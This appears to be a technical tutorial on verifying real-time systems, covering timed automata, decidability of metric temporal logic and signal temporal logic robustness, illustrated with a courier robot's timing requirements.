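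Her automaton has four clocks and a loop. After a run has taken the loop α times, x₃ − x₁ and x₄ − x₂ both equal 2α + 5, so x₂ − x₁ always equals x₄ − x₃. The edge to an error location requires x₂ − x₁ > 2 and x₄ − x₃ < 2, so no run can take it. But when 2α + 5 is larger than the largest constant, extrapolation discards the two equations and therefore the equality between the differences. The algorithm then reports that the error location is reachable. With a larger constant, the same error occurs at a larger α, and Bouyer proved that no other way of enlarging zones to a finite set of zones can avoid it.

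Extrapolation only adds clock values, so the only mistake it can cause is to report an unreachable state as reachable. In a safety check, this is a false alarm, which wastes an engineer's time but doesn't hide a fault. The mistake is more serious when a planner searches for a successful run, because the planner could return a plan that the robot cannot carry out.

Designers can avoid diagonal constraints because, as Alur and Dill note, these constraints don't increase what timed automata can express. The automaton can test x ≤ 7 when the robot enters the bay, instead of x − y ≤ 7 when the robot leaves, and record the result by using two copies of "in bay". Replacing many such constraints can require many copies.

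The newer solution leaves the zones as they are and changes the stopping rule. A program drops a new zone if an earlier zone at the same location can match it, meaning that for every point v in the new zone, the earlier zone has a point v′ that satisfies, after any delay, every relevant guard that v satisfies after the same delay. A guard is relevant if a run could still reach it before resetting its clocks. On Bouyer's automaton, the search stops at the second zone in each location of the loop and correctly finds the error location unreachable. Bouyer and colleagues report that the matching test takes time quadratic in the number of clocks without diagonal constraints but is NP-complete with them. The open-source tool TChecker uses this approach.

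### Where the tools run out

According to Bouyer and colleagues, searches usually produce few zones for each location, and the main bottleneck is the number of locations in the product. The quarry measurements in the previous section are consistent with this, since each loader was easy on its own but a handful together exhausted the computer's memory. Bouyer and colleagues also describe a robotics application in which the automata have only three clocks but a very large number of locations, and a tool verified the small instances but not the large ones.

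Independent events make the problem worse. Suppose loader A finishes digging and resets x, and loader B finishes unloading and resets y. If A finishes first, the zone has x ≥ y, and if B finishes first, it has y ≥ x. In an untimed model, both orders lead to the same state, so a program can explore one and skip the other. With clocks, the two zones differ even if no later guard depends on the order. Researchers have tried letting each automaton keep its own local time until it must synchronise with another. Both orders then give the same result, but Bouyer and colleagues report a proof that no finite abstraction of this model both works for all timed automata and still lets the program skip orders.

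Questions about infinite runs, such as whether the robot can keep returning to its charger forever, are also harder in practice. For reachability, a program can discard a new zone that lies inside an earlier one. Doing this when looking for an infinite run could make the program find a loop that no real run can follow. The simplest safe rule is to merge only equal zones, but this leaves many more zones to explore. Newer algorithms relax this rule.

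When locations are the bottleneck, a tool such as the model checker nuXmv may do better. It translates the search into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. Bouyer and colleagues consider it a powerful alternative for models with many discrete states, and they recommend having both kinds of tool available.

### Universality, inclusion and complement

Reachability concerns a single automaton. When the system and the specification are both timed automata, the inclusion problem is to decide whether the specification accepts every timed word the system can produce. Universality is the special case of deciding whether an automaton accepts every possible timed word. Alur and Dill proved that no algorithm can solve either problem in general.

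Their proof uses a program with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Such programs can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can predict in general what they will do. A timed word records one step of the program in each time unit, as a symbol for the current instruction followed by as many *a*'s as the value of one counter and as many *b*'s as the value of the other. Because time is dense, any number of symbols fits into one time unit. If a counter stays the same from one step to the next, each of its symbols must have a copy exactly one time unit later, with no additional copies.

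A timed automaton cannot check that such a record is correct, but it can accept all the incorrect ones. A run can reset a clock at any one *a* and accept if no *a* comes when the clock reads 1. Other runs detect other mistakes. The automaton therefore accepts every timed word unless a correct record exists, so an algorithm for universality would decide whether the program has a computation of the recorded kind. Alur and Dill choose computations that return to the first instruction infinitely often. Deciding whether one exists is even harder than the halting problem, so there is no algorithm for universality.

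Inclusion is usually tested by building the complement of the specification (an automaton that accepts everything the specification rejects) and checking whether the system can produce any of those words. Some timed automata have no complement. The standard example is the language of timed words over one symbol *a* in which at least two *a*'s are exactly 1 time unit apart. The door automaton in the previous section accepts this language, with 3 minutes as the unit. The complement consists of the words in which no two *a*'s are exactly 1 unit apart. No timed automaton accepts exactly those words, because it would have to time every recent *a* at once, which is also why the door automaton has no deterministic equivalent.

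This affects how a designer should write a requirement. Suppose the security team wants the door never to open twice exactly 3 minutes apart. The door automaton describes the violations, so the team can combine it with a model of the building and check whether the combination has an accepting run, which is a decidable reachability question. If the door must instead open twice exactly 3 minutes apart at some point, the automaton describes correct behaviour. The violations are then the complement of its language, and no timed automaton accepts exactly that complement.

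### Specifications that an algorithm can check

Deterministic automata avoid the problem because they have at most one run on each word. Adding a "failed" location ensures that every word has a run, and swapping the accepting and non-accepting locations then gives the complement for finite words. For infinite words, Alur and Dill construct the complement using a richer acceptance condition, which lists the permitted sets of locations that a run may visit infinitely often. They show that inclusion is PSPACE-complete if the specification is deterministic, even if the system model is not. The courier's automaton therefore works as a specification. But no algorithm can always tell whether a nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent.

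In an event-clock automaton, the designer can't choose when clocks reset. Each symbol has one clock for the time since it last occurred and may have another for the time until it next occurs. At each point in a word, every run has the same clock values, so an equivalent deterministic automaton always exists and inclusion is decidable. The courier's requirements fit this form if *start* counts as an event. For example, the time since *collect* must be at most 10 at delivery. The door example doesn't fit, because the clock for *open* measures only from the most recent opening, and the matching opening may be earlier.

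For finite words, inclusion is also decidable if the specification has only one clock, even if the specification is nondeterministic. After any finite input, such an automaton has finitely many possible pairs of location and clock reading. The number of pairs has no upper bound, but the algorithm can write each set of pairs as a string over a finite alphabet, ordered by the fractional parts of the clock readings. In any infinite sequence of these strings, some string's letters all appear in the same order in a later string. The algorithm can discard the later string, so the search must end. This result covers the door automaton and its requirement that two openings occur exactly 3 minutes apart.

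The guarantee is weak in practice because the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The problem is undecidable for infinite words, even with one clock. The next section explains how the same kind of argument shows that metric temporal logic is decidable on finite words.

### Stopwatches, sums and batteries

Regions work because an automaton can compare a delay only with a constant. They stop working if guards can add clocks, as in x + y = x′ + y′. In Alur and Dill's proof, such an automaton uses the length of a delay as a counter with no upper limit and checks that the next delay is the same length, one unit longer or one unit shorter. It can therefore simulate the two-counter program, so even reachability becomes undecidable.

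A stopwatch brings addition back in a less obvious way. If it runs for d₁, pauses, and then runs for d₂, it reads d₁ + d₂, and a guard can require this sum to equal 1. Requiring both d₁ + d₂ = 1 and d₂ + d₃ = 1 forces d₁ = d₃, so the automaton can copy a duration exactly. Even durations between 0 and 1 can encode a counter of any size, for instance by representing n as 1/2ⁿ. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that adding a single stopwatch to a timed automaton makes reachability undecidable.

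The relaxed disinfecting rule, which requires a total of 3 minutes over any number of visits, uses this kind of stopwatch. But if the robot makes at most five visits, the total is a sum of at most five unknown durations, and a solver for linear inequalities can handle it. The problem can be undecidable only when the number of steps is unlimited.

The courier's battery raises a similar difficulty. A hybrid automaton allows variables that change at other rates or follow differential equations, and reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable in general. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) identify a large class for which it is decidable, again in PSPACE. In these automata, each variable changes at a rate within fixed limits, independently of the others, and must take a new starting value whenever the limits change. A battery that always drains by 1 to 2 percentage points a minute meets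 these conditions, but one that drains faster on a slope does not, because its charge carries over when the robot reaches the slope and the limits change.

A variable that accumulates at different rates causes fewer problems if no guard tests it. In a weighted timed automaton, each location has a cost per unit of time, such as the energy used per minute, and each transition can have a fixed cost. A computer can find the lowest total cost of reaching a location by using a refinement of regions called the corner-point abstraction or, in practice, zones that also carry a cost. An engineer can therefore compute the least energy the courier needs for its delivery. Adding a guard that sends the robot to the charger when the energy falls below 20% would take the model out of this class.

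### When whole-number times are enough

*What good are digital clocks?* (Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli, 1992) works out when checking only whole-number times gives a correct answer about real time. The result depends on rounding the times in a timed word. Each number ε from 0 up to but not including 1 gives one digitization of the word, which rounds every event's time down if its fractional part is at most ε and up otherwise.

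A system is closed under digitization if every digitization of each of its timed words is also one of its words. A specification is closed under inverse digitization if a word satisfies it whenever all the word's digitizations do. *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics* (2018) states the theorem that if both conditions hold, checking the whole-number words is enough. If a real-time word of the system violates the specification, then so does at least one of its digitizations. That digitization is also a word of the system, so a search of the whole-number words finds it.

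The two runs in the first section looked the same on a whole-minute clock. The late robot collected at 3.1 minutes and delivered at 13.9. With ε = 0.5, these times become 3 and 14, and the 11-minute gap reveals the violation. For the robot that was on time, no ε gives a gap of more than 10 minutes. The whole-minute clock missed the violation because it always rounds down, which gives only one of the possible digitizations of each run.

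An automaton is closed under digitization if its guards use only ≤ and ≥ with whole-number constants, because rounding with a fixed ε never turns a gap of at most 10 into one of more than 10. Strict guards can break this. The courier's automaton has the guard y < 3 for a short visit, and a visit of 2.8 minutes can round to 3, which the guard rejects. Replacing < with ≤ in a system model fixes the problem and adds only borderline behaviour. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Revisiting Digitization, Robustness, and Decidability for Timed Automata*, call this a safe approximation that is always available. The method also needs timed words that allow simultaneous events, since rounding can give two events the same time.

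When both conditions hold, inclusion becomes decidable, and in practice verification is often much faster. Single deadlines and single minimum durations are closed under inverse digitization, and Ouaknine and Worrell note that most common specifications are too. The courier's second requirement, which only one of several visits has to satisfy, is not. Suppose the program makes the robot leave the bay between 2 and 3 minutes after entering, return exactly 3 minutes later, and leave for good exactly 8 minutes after first entering. If it moves only at whole minutes, it first leaves at minute 2 or minute 3. Leaving at minute 2 makes the second visit last 3 minutes, from minute 5 to minute 8, and leaving at minute 3 makes the first visit last 3 minutes. Every whole-number run therefore contains the required unbroken stay of 3 minutes. In real time, the robot can leave after 2.5 minutes and return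 at 5.5, so that both visits last only 2.5 minutes.

A designer cannot rely on software to catch every such case. Ouaknine and Worrell proved that an algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton is closed under digitization, but that no algorithm can decide in general whether it is closed under inverse digitization.

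## What does metric temporal logic express, and why do exact times make it undecidable?

A timed automaton expresses a requirement as a machine with locations and clocks, while metric temporal logic (MTL) uses a formula, which is often shorter and easier to negate or combine with others. Before relying on a formula, an engineer needs to know whether an algorithm can check it. This depends mainly on whether the formula uses exact times, such as "exactly 1 minute later", whether the semantics are pointwise or continuous, and whether runs can be infinite.

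### Until, eventually and always

Over timed words, Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*, build formulas from events such as *collect*, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and operators that carry a time interval. The main operator is "until". The formula φ U[a,b] ψ holds at an event if two conditions are met:

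- ψ holds at that event or a later one, between a and b time units away.
- φ holds at every event before then, starting with the present one.

The endpoints are whole numbers, and the upper one can be infinite. A round bracket excludes an endpoint, so [0,3) contains every time from 0 up to but not including 3. U without an interval means U[0,∞).

Two common operators are abbreviations:

- F[a,b] φ ("eventually") stands for true U[a,b] φ. It means that φ holds at some event between a and b time units from now.
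- G[a,b] φ ("always") stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. It means that φ holds at every event between a and b time units from now.

A timed word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the word's first event. Times are measured from that event, so moving the whole mission 5 minutes later doesn't affect whether the word satisfies the formula.

*The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, by Alur, Feder and Henzinger, uses the continuous semantics instead. The formula φ U[a,b] ψ holds at time t if ψ holds at some moment between t + a and t + b, and φ holds at every moment strictly between t and that one. Ouaknine and Worrell also include an operator for the next event, but Alur and colleagues omit it because dense time has no next moment.

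### The courier's requirements as formulas

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect within 14 minutes | F[0,14] *collect* |
| 2. Disinfect for 3 unbroken minutes | G(*collect* → (¬*deliver* U (*enter* ∧ (¬(*leave* ∨ *deliver*) U[3,∞) *leave*)))) |
| 3. Deliver within 10 minutes of collection | G(*collect* → F[0,10] *deliver*) |
| 4. Keep the battery at 20% or more | G ¬*low* |

In the second formula, the inner "until", evaluated at an *enter* event, means that the robot's next *leave* comes at least 3 minutes later, with no delivery in between. The outer "until" means that such a visit begins before any delivery. The formula still holds if shorter visits come first.

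If a proposition *bay* is true whenever the robot is in the bay, the continuous semantics allows a simpler formula for the stay itself, G[0,3) *bay*. The round bracket lets the robot leave at exactly minute 3.

Small changes to such formulas can alter their meaning a great deal:

| Formula | What the designer wanted | A run that satisfies the formula anyway |
|---|---|---|
| G(*enter* → F[3,3] *bay*) | Every visit lasts 3 minutes | The robot leaves after 1 minute and is back in the bay from minute 2 to minute 5, then never visits again for less than 3 minutes |
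| F(*enter* ∧ F[3,∞) *leave*) | Some visit lasts 3 minutes | Two visits, from 14 to 15 and from 16 to 17.5 |
| F[0,24] *deliver* | Delivery within 10 minutes of collection | Collection at 2, delivery at 20 |
| *collect* → F[0,10] *deliver* | Delivery within 10 minutes of collection | Any run that begins with *start* |

The first formula requires presence only at minute 3, not throughout the 3 minutes. In the second, the last *leave* comes 3.5 minutes after the first *enter*, but that *leave* ends a different visit. The last formula has no G, so it applies only to the first event, which is not a collection.

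The first mistake has a different effect under pointwise semantics. F[3,3] *bay* requires an event at exactly minute 3, so a robot that stays for 5 minutes violates it if no event occurs at that moment. Conversely, G[3,3] *bay* holds whenever no event occurs at exactly minute 3, even if the robot left long before.

### Copying a machine's memory forward

The two basic problems for a logic like MTL are satisfiability and model checking. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether at least one run satisfies a formula, which helps engineers find requirements that contradict each other. Model checking is the problem of deciding whether every run of a given timed automaton satisfies the formula. Both problems are undecidable for MTL under continuous semantics.

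The undecidability proof encodes a Turing machine as a formula. A Turing machine has finitely many states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. No algorithm can decide in general whether it halts. A configuration consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the machine's state. The formula describes a run in which each configuration lasts one time unit and each tape cell's symbol occurs at some moment in that unit.

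Suppose the tape holds 1 0 1 and the head is on the middle cell in state q. The machine's rule is to write 1, move right and change to state r. The first two configurations could look like this:

| Configuration | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 at time 0.2 | 0, head in state q, at time 0.5 | 1 at time 0.8 |
| Second | 1 at time 1.2 | 1 at time 1.5 | 1, head in state r, at time 1.8 |

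The formula requires four things:

- Each cell that the head does not affect has a copy exactly 1 time unit later. The operator F[1,1] expresses this.
- The cells that the head does affect change according to the machine's rules. There are finitely many rules, so the formula can list them.
- If there is no symbol at some moment, there is none exactly 1 time unit later, except when the machine adds a cell to its tape.
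- The machine eventually reaches its halting state.

Such a run exists if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm for satisfiability would solve the halting problem. As in the proof that universality is undecidable for timed automata, dense time allows any number of symbols in one time unit. The proof also needs exact times, because with F(0.9,1.1) in place of F[1,1], two cells could share one copy, and the tape would lose information.

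A formula can directly require a correct record, whereas the automaton in the universality proof could only detect mistakes in one. Alur and colleagues note that a single operator with an exact time, F[1,1], is enough. Using two-counter machines, they show that satisfiability is harder than the halting problem. A program can confirm that any halting machine halts by running it until it stops, but no program can confirm that every satisfiable formula is satisfiable.

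### Extra symbols under pointwise semantics

Researchers had claimed that any temporal logic that can express exact times is undecidable under both pointwise and continuous semantics. In 2005, Ouaknine and Worrell showed that this is false for pointwise semantics over finite words.

Under pointwise semantics, the argument fails at the third requirement. Suppose a stray symbol appears at time 1.6 and nothing happened at 0.6. Under continuous semantics, the formula is false at 0.6, because there is no symbol then but there is one exactly 1 time unit later. Pointwise semantics evaluates the formula only at events, so it doesn't check 0.6. The copying rule still ensures that no symbol disappears, but new ones can appear at any time. MTL can therefore describe only faulty machines, with what Ouaknine and Worrell call insertion errors.

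Adding operators that refer to the past makes the logic undecidable again. A formula can then require each symbol to be a copy of one that appeared exactly 1 time unit earlier, which rules out stray symbols.

Without past operators, satisfiability over finite words is decidable, but the cost is extreme. To show this, Ouaknine and Worrell use channel machines, which are finite automata with a queue of unlimited length. When the machine writes a message m to the queue, the formula requires it to read m exactly 1 time unit later:

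G(*write m* → F[1,1] *read m*).

Messages then leave the queue in the order they entered. The queue's contents at time t are the messages the machine reads between t and t + 1, including any stray ones. The formula also requires the run to end in a given state with nothing left to read. Deciding whether a faulty channel machine can do this takes non-primitive recursive time, which means the running time outgrows every function computable with only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. For example, it outgrows a tower of exponentials whose height is the length of the input.

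Ouaknine and Worrell proved a year later, in *On Metric Temporal Logic and Faulty Turing Machines*, that the problem becomes undecidable again over infinite words. A formula can then require a machine state to recur infinitely often, and no algorithm can decide whether a faulty channel machine that can test for an empty queue has such a run.

### What is decidable, and at what cost

Each way of restoring decidability gives up something. Alur and colleagues give up exact times. Their metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is MTL without intervals that consist of a single point. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, in *The Cost of Punctuality*, keep exact times and restrict the formulas in other ways:

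- In Bounded MTL, every interval has finite length. This excludes a plain G, so it cannot express that something must always hold.
- In Safety MTL, "until" has only finite intervals, but G can be unlimited. Any violation then shows up after finite time. (The rule applies once all negations stand directly in front of events.)
- In coFlat-MTL, an "until" with an infinite interval can have only an untimed formula on its right side, and a matching rule applies to its negation. An unlimited G can still apply to any formula in this logic.

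In the table, EXPSPACE means a problem can be solved using memory at most exponential in the length of the input, and "non-elementary" means the time and memory needed grow faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials.

| Logic | Semantics and length | Satisfiability | Model checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL | continuous, infinite | undecidable | undecidable | Alur and colleagues, Ouaknine and Worrell |
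| MTL | whole-number times, infinite | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | Alur and Henzinger, as Ouaknine and Worrell report |
| MITL | continuous or pointwise, infinite | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | Alur and colleagues, Bouyer and colleagues |
| MTL | pointwise, finite | decidable, non-primitive recursive | decidable, non-primitive recursive | Ouaknine and Worrell |
| MTL | pointwise, infinite | undecidable | undecidable | Ouaknine and Worrell |
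| Safety MTL | pointwise, infinite | decidable, non-elementary | decidable, non-primitive recursive | Bouyer and colleagues |
| Bounded MTL | pointwise, infinite | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | Bouyer and colleagues |
| coFlat-MTL | pointwise, infinite | undecidable | EXPSPACE-complete | Bouyer and colleagues |
| MTL up to a fixed time N | pointwise, N time units | in EXPSPACE | in EXPSPACE | follows from the result for Bounded MTL |

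The last row is time-bounded verification, in which only the first N time units matter. To reduce it to Bounded MTL, we make every event after time N a dummy event *idle*, cut every interval off at N, and require that the event that satisfies an "until" is not *idle*. The new formula has only finite intervals and is not much longer than the old one. The courier's task is over by minute 24, so its requirements would stay decidable even if they used exact times.

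A time limit does not limit the number of events that can occur within it. Bouyer and colleagues give a Bounded MTL formula in which every event leads to two events about 1 time unit later, for 2ⁿ time units. The formula's length grows only in proportion to n, but for n = 5 it forces more than 4 billion events into a single time unit. Storing them all would take too much memory, so their algorithm examines a small part of the run at a time.

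Another restriction is to set a limit in advance on the number of events per time unit. Ouaknine and Worrell credit Wilke with showing that this makes satisfiability decidable. Such a limit is a natural assumption for a robot whose software reports at most a hundred events a second.

The courier's formulas use no exact times, so they belong to MITL. All their intervals start at 0 or have no upper limit, and for this part of MITL Alur and colleagues reduce the memory needed for checking from exponential to polynomial. Computing a controller that enforces a formula is harder than checking the formula, and is undecidable in general even for MITL.

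### From a formula to an automaton that splits

Most algorithms for these problems first translate the formula into an automaton. Ouaknine and Worrell use one-clock alternating timed automata. When such an automaton reads an event, it can choose between several moves, as a nondeterministic automaton does, but it can also split into several copies, each with its own location and clock. At the end of a finite word, every remaining copy must be in an accepting location.

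Take the rule "whenever the robot leaves the zone, it returns within 1 minute", or G(*leave* → F[0,1] *return*). The automaton has two locations:

| Location | On *leave* | On *return* |
|---|---|---|
| watching (accepting) | stay, and start a new copy in "waiting" with its clock at 0 | stay |
| waiting (not accepting) | stay | end this copy if its clock reads at most 1, otherwise stay |

Suppose the robot leaves at 2.0, returns at 2.7, leaves at 3.5 and returns at 4.8. At 2.0 the automaton splits into two copies. One stays in "watching" for later departures, and the other enters "waiting" for this return. At 2.7 the waiting copy's clock reads 0.7, so the copy ends. The departure at 3.5 starts another waiting copy, whose clock reads 1.3 at the next return. This copy can never end, because its clock only increases. It is still in "waiting" when the word ends, so the automaton rejects the word.

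Each departure needs its own copy because its minute starts at a different time. With one robot, the waits overlap only if the robot is already late. Suppose instead that several robots use the zone, and the gate reports only *leave* and *return* without saying which robot passed. It reports departures at 2.0 and 2.9 and a return at 3.3. A single clock reset at the second departure would read 0.4 at the return, so the automaton would not detect that the first departure had no return within a minute. With separate copies, the clocks read 1.3 and 0.4, and the first copy detects the violation.

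The general translation works the same way. Each "until" in the formula becomes a location. At each event, a copy in the location for φ U[a,b] ψ can stop waiting if ψ holds and its clock is between a and b, or keep waiting if φ holds. In either case, checking φ or ψ can start further copies. The location is not accepting, so an accepting run cannot have a copy still waiting there at the end of the word.

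To negate a formula, the algorithm swaps "and" with "or" in the transitions, negates the clock conditions, and swaps accepting with non-accepting locations. This does not work for ordinary timed automata, none of which can check that the door never opens twice exactly 3 minutes apart. An alternating automaton can check this by starting a copy at each opening and rejecting if the door opens again when that copy's clock reads 3.

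The number of copies has no upper limit, so the search for an accepted word uses the same stopping rule as the inclusion test for one-clock specifications: it discards a set of copies that contains a match for an earlier set. This is safe because the extra copies only add obligations, so any continuation that satisfies the larger set also satisfies the smaller one. By Higman's lemma, the search always ends. For model checking, the algorithm negates the formula and runs its automaton alongside the model of the system. With two clocks per copy, the problem becomes undecidable.

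The set of copies is also a compact record of the obligations still open, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses it as a learning agent's memory.

### From MITL to ordinary timed automata

Tools such as Uppaal need an ordinary timed automaton with a fixed number of clocks. One clock is enough for "returns within 1 minute", because the next return ends all the waits and the oldest wait reaches its deadline first. The automaton can therefore drop the newer copies.

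An interval with two positive endpoints takes more work. Suppose every departure must have a return between 1 and 2 minutes later. If every departure between times t and t + 1 has a suitable return, then at most two returns are enough for all of them, the last one up to t + 2 and the first one after t + 2. The automaton can guess which of the two each departure will use and group the departures accordingly. For each group it needs only the clocks of the oldest and newest departures, since a return is suitable for the whole group if the newest clock reads at least 1 and the oldest at most 2.

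A wait lasts up to 2 minutes and can overlap at most three of these one-minute stretches, so this method needs at most six groups and 12 clocks. If the interval is [1, 1.1], the stretches are 0.1 minutes long, so up to 12 can overlap a wait, and the method needs up to 24 groups and 48 clocks. As the interval shrinks towards a single point, the number of clocks grows without limit.

This also helps explain why checking MITL formulas takes exponential memory. The interval [1000, 1001] takes a few digits to write, but the automaton built from it has thousands of clocks. Checking whether a timed automaton accepts anything takes memory polynomial in the number of clocks, and here the number of clocks is exponential in the number of digits.

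*On MITL and alternating timed automata* (2013) gives a general method of this kind. It starts from the alternating automaton and applies functions that limit the number of clock copies without changing which words the automaton accepts. In an earlier proof, Alur and colleagues built timed automata directly from MITL. Bouyer and colleagues call that proof quite complicated and list a 2006 construction by Maler, Ničković and Pnueli among the newer or simpler alternatives.

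MightyL, a tool Brihaye and colleagues presented in 2017, does the whole translation through alternating automata and produces a network of timed automata. *MITL Model Checking via Generalized Timed Automata and a New Liveness Algorithm* (2024) identifies a difficulty with this approach. A formula often limits the time until a future event, while an ordinary clock measures the time since a past one. The paper therefore uses automata that also have clocks for future events, similar to those in event-clock automata. *MightyPPL* (2025) extends MITL verification to formulas about the past and to Pnueli modalities, which require several things to happen in a given order within one interval.

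### Do specifications need exact times?

The practical argument for MITL is that no device can confirm an exact time. If a log records a return 1.000 minutes after a departure, the true gap may be slightly shorter or longer. Alur and colleagues suggest replacing "exactly 5" with "more than 4.9 and less than 5.1", with a tolerance as small as the designer likes. Counting in tenths of a unit turns these endpoints into the whole numbers 49 and 51.

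MITL can also express some exact times. For example, "the next return comes exactly 5 minutes later" means that there is no return before 5 minutes and at least one by then:

G(0,5) ¬*return* ∧ F(0,5] *return*.

Neither interval is a single point. MITL cannot express the weaker requirement that some return comes exactly 5 minutes later, whatever happens before it.

Bouyer and colleagues argue that some useful specifications do need exact times. In their example, a process that requests a lock must get it within 1 time unit and release it exactly 1 time unit after that:

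G(*request* → F[0,1] (*acquire* ∧ F[1,1] *release*)).

This formula is not in MITL. But if only one process can hold the lock at a time, the release in question is also the next one, so the designer can use the MITL formula for the next event instead.

The loss matters more when several waits overlap. Suppose a conveyor carries parcels past a scanner and drops each one into a chute exactly 1 minute later. The formula G(*scan* → F[1,1] *drop*) requires a separate drop for each parcel, because scans at different times require drops at different times. With a tolerance of 0.1 minutes, two scans 0.05 minutes apart can share one drop, so a lost parcel could go unnoticed. A smaller tolerance helps only if the designer knows how close together the scans can be. The ability to match events one to one using exact times also allowed a formula to copy a machine's tape.

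Exact times are reasonable here because the specification describes a model of the conveyor, and the delay in that model is exact by definition. A designer could use coFlat-MTL, which contains both the lock formula and the conveyor formula and has the same worst-case complexity for model checking as MITL. Bouyer and colleagues believe that it covers nearly everything an engineer would want to check, but they present no implementation. A robot task like the courier's consists of deadlines and minimum durations, so it can be specified without exact times.

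## How does signal temporal logic handle real-valued thresholds and margins?

A proposition such as *low* doesn't record how far the courier's charge stays above 20%. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps that margin, so a program can give each run both a verdict and a score that shows by how much the run met or missed the requirement.

### From inequalities to true-or-false signals

The basic statements of STL are inequalities such as b ≥ 20, where b(t) is the battery charge in per cent, or d ≤ 1, where d(t) is the robot's distance from the bay in metres. Each can take the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x(t) lists the measured quantities at time t. For example, b ≥ 20 becomes b − 20 ≥ 0, and d ≤ 1 becomes 1 − d ≥ 0. Formulas combine these inequalities using MTL's connectives and timed operators, normally under continuous semantics.

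Each inequality turns a real-valued signal into a true-or-false signal, and each operator turns true-or-false signals into another one. Suppose the robot is within 1 metre of the bay from minute 14 to minute 17.5 and at no other time. Then:

- d ≤ 1 is true from minute 14 to minute 17.5.
- G[0,3] (d ≤ 1) is true from minute 14 to minute 14.5, because a 3-minute stay can begin at any of those moments.
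- F[0,5] G[0,3] (d ≤ 1) is true from minute 9 to minute 14.5, because from each of those moments such a stay begins within 5 minutes.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula's true-or-false signal is true at time 0.

Apart from its inequalities, STL works like MITL. Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, based it on a part of MITL with bounded intervals and added a fixed mapping from continuous values to propositions. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, also allows unbounded intervals, past operators and exact times. Exact times make MTL undecidable when an algorithm must consider every possible run, but they don't cause this problem when a program checks one recorded signal.

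The settling requirement from the first section becomes

G(|x| < 6 ∧ (↑*trigger* → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1))),

where ↑*trigger* is true at the moment the trigger rises. The combination F G means "at some point within the deadline, begin an unbroken stay", which is also what the courier has to do in the bay.

### Computing robustness

The score of a formula is its robustness. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, define it by one rule for each kind of formula:

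| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ at t |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values at t |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values at t |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each time t′ between t + a and t + b, take the smaller of ψ's value at t′ and φ's lowest value between t and t′; the result is the highest of these |

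Strictly, "lowest" and "highest" mean the infimum and supremum, since a signal may approach a value without reaching it. The robustness of a run is the formula's value at time 0.

For the battery requirement, G[0,24] (b ≥ 20), robustness is the lowest charge in the first 24 minutes, minus 20. A run whose lowest charge is 21% has robustness 1, and one whose lowest charge is 80% has robustness 60.

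### A visit to the bay

Suppose the robot records its distance d from the bay, in metres, once a minute. The requirement "at some time within 5 minutes, stay within 1 metre for 3 minutes" is written F[0,5] G[0,3] (1 − d ≥ 0).

| Minute | Distance d (metres) | 1 − d | Lowest value of 1 − d from this minute to 3 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −5 | −5 |
| 1 | 4 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
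| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| 7 | 2 | −1 | |
| 8 | 3 | −2 | |

The third column applies the rule for the inequality, and the fourth applies the rule for G[0,3]. For example, the window that starts at minute 3 contains the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, so its minimum is 0.3. F[0,5] then takes the highest of the six minima, −5, −3, −1, 0.3, −1 and −2. The robustness is therefore 0.3, which is positive, so the run satisfies the formula. The best stay runs from minute 3 to minute 6, and the robot is closest to the limit at minute 6, when it is 0.3 metres inside.

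This calculation uses only the recorded minutes. If the program instead joins the samples with straight lines, a window can start between two samples, and starting slightly before minute 3 turns out to be better. Let the window start at minute 2 + u, with u between 0 and 1. At its start, the value on the line from −1 to 0.4 is −1 + 1.4u. At its end, 3 minutes later, the value on the line from 0.5 to 0.3 is 0.5 − 0.2u. An earlier start raises the value at the end and lowers the value at the start, so the best window makes them equal:

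−1 + 1.4u = 0.5 − 0.2u, so u = 0.9375.

The value is then 0.3125 at both ends and higher everywhere between them, so the robustness is 0.3125, for a stay from minute 2.9375 to minute 5.9375. Deshmukh and colleagues instead hold each value constant until the next sample, which gives 0.3 again. None of these methods shows what the robot did between samples. A later section covers this problem along with the other effects of sampling.

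### What the sign and the size guarantee

A formula holds if its robustness is positive and fails if its robustness is negative. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved this in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* for MTL formulas whose propositions stand for sets of permitted values. They also point out that a robustness of 0 doesn't show whether the formula holds. When the charge b is exactly 20%, both b ≥ 20 and its negation have robustness 0, although only the first is true. Deshmukh and colleagues count 0 as satisfied by convention, which can give the wrong answer at the boundary.

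The size of the robustness value r is a margin, because any signal that differs from this one by less than |r| at every moment gets the same verdict. In the sampled example, every distance reading could be wrong by up to 0.29 metres, in either direction and by a different amount each minute, and the robot would still have made a valid visit.

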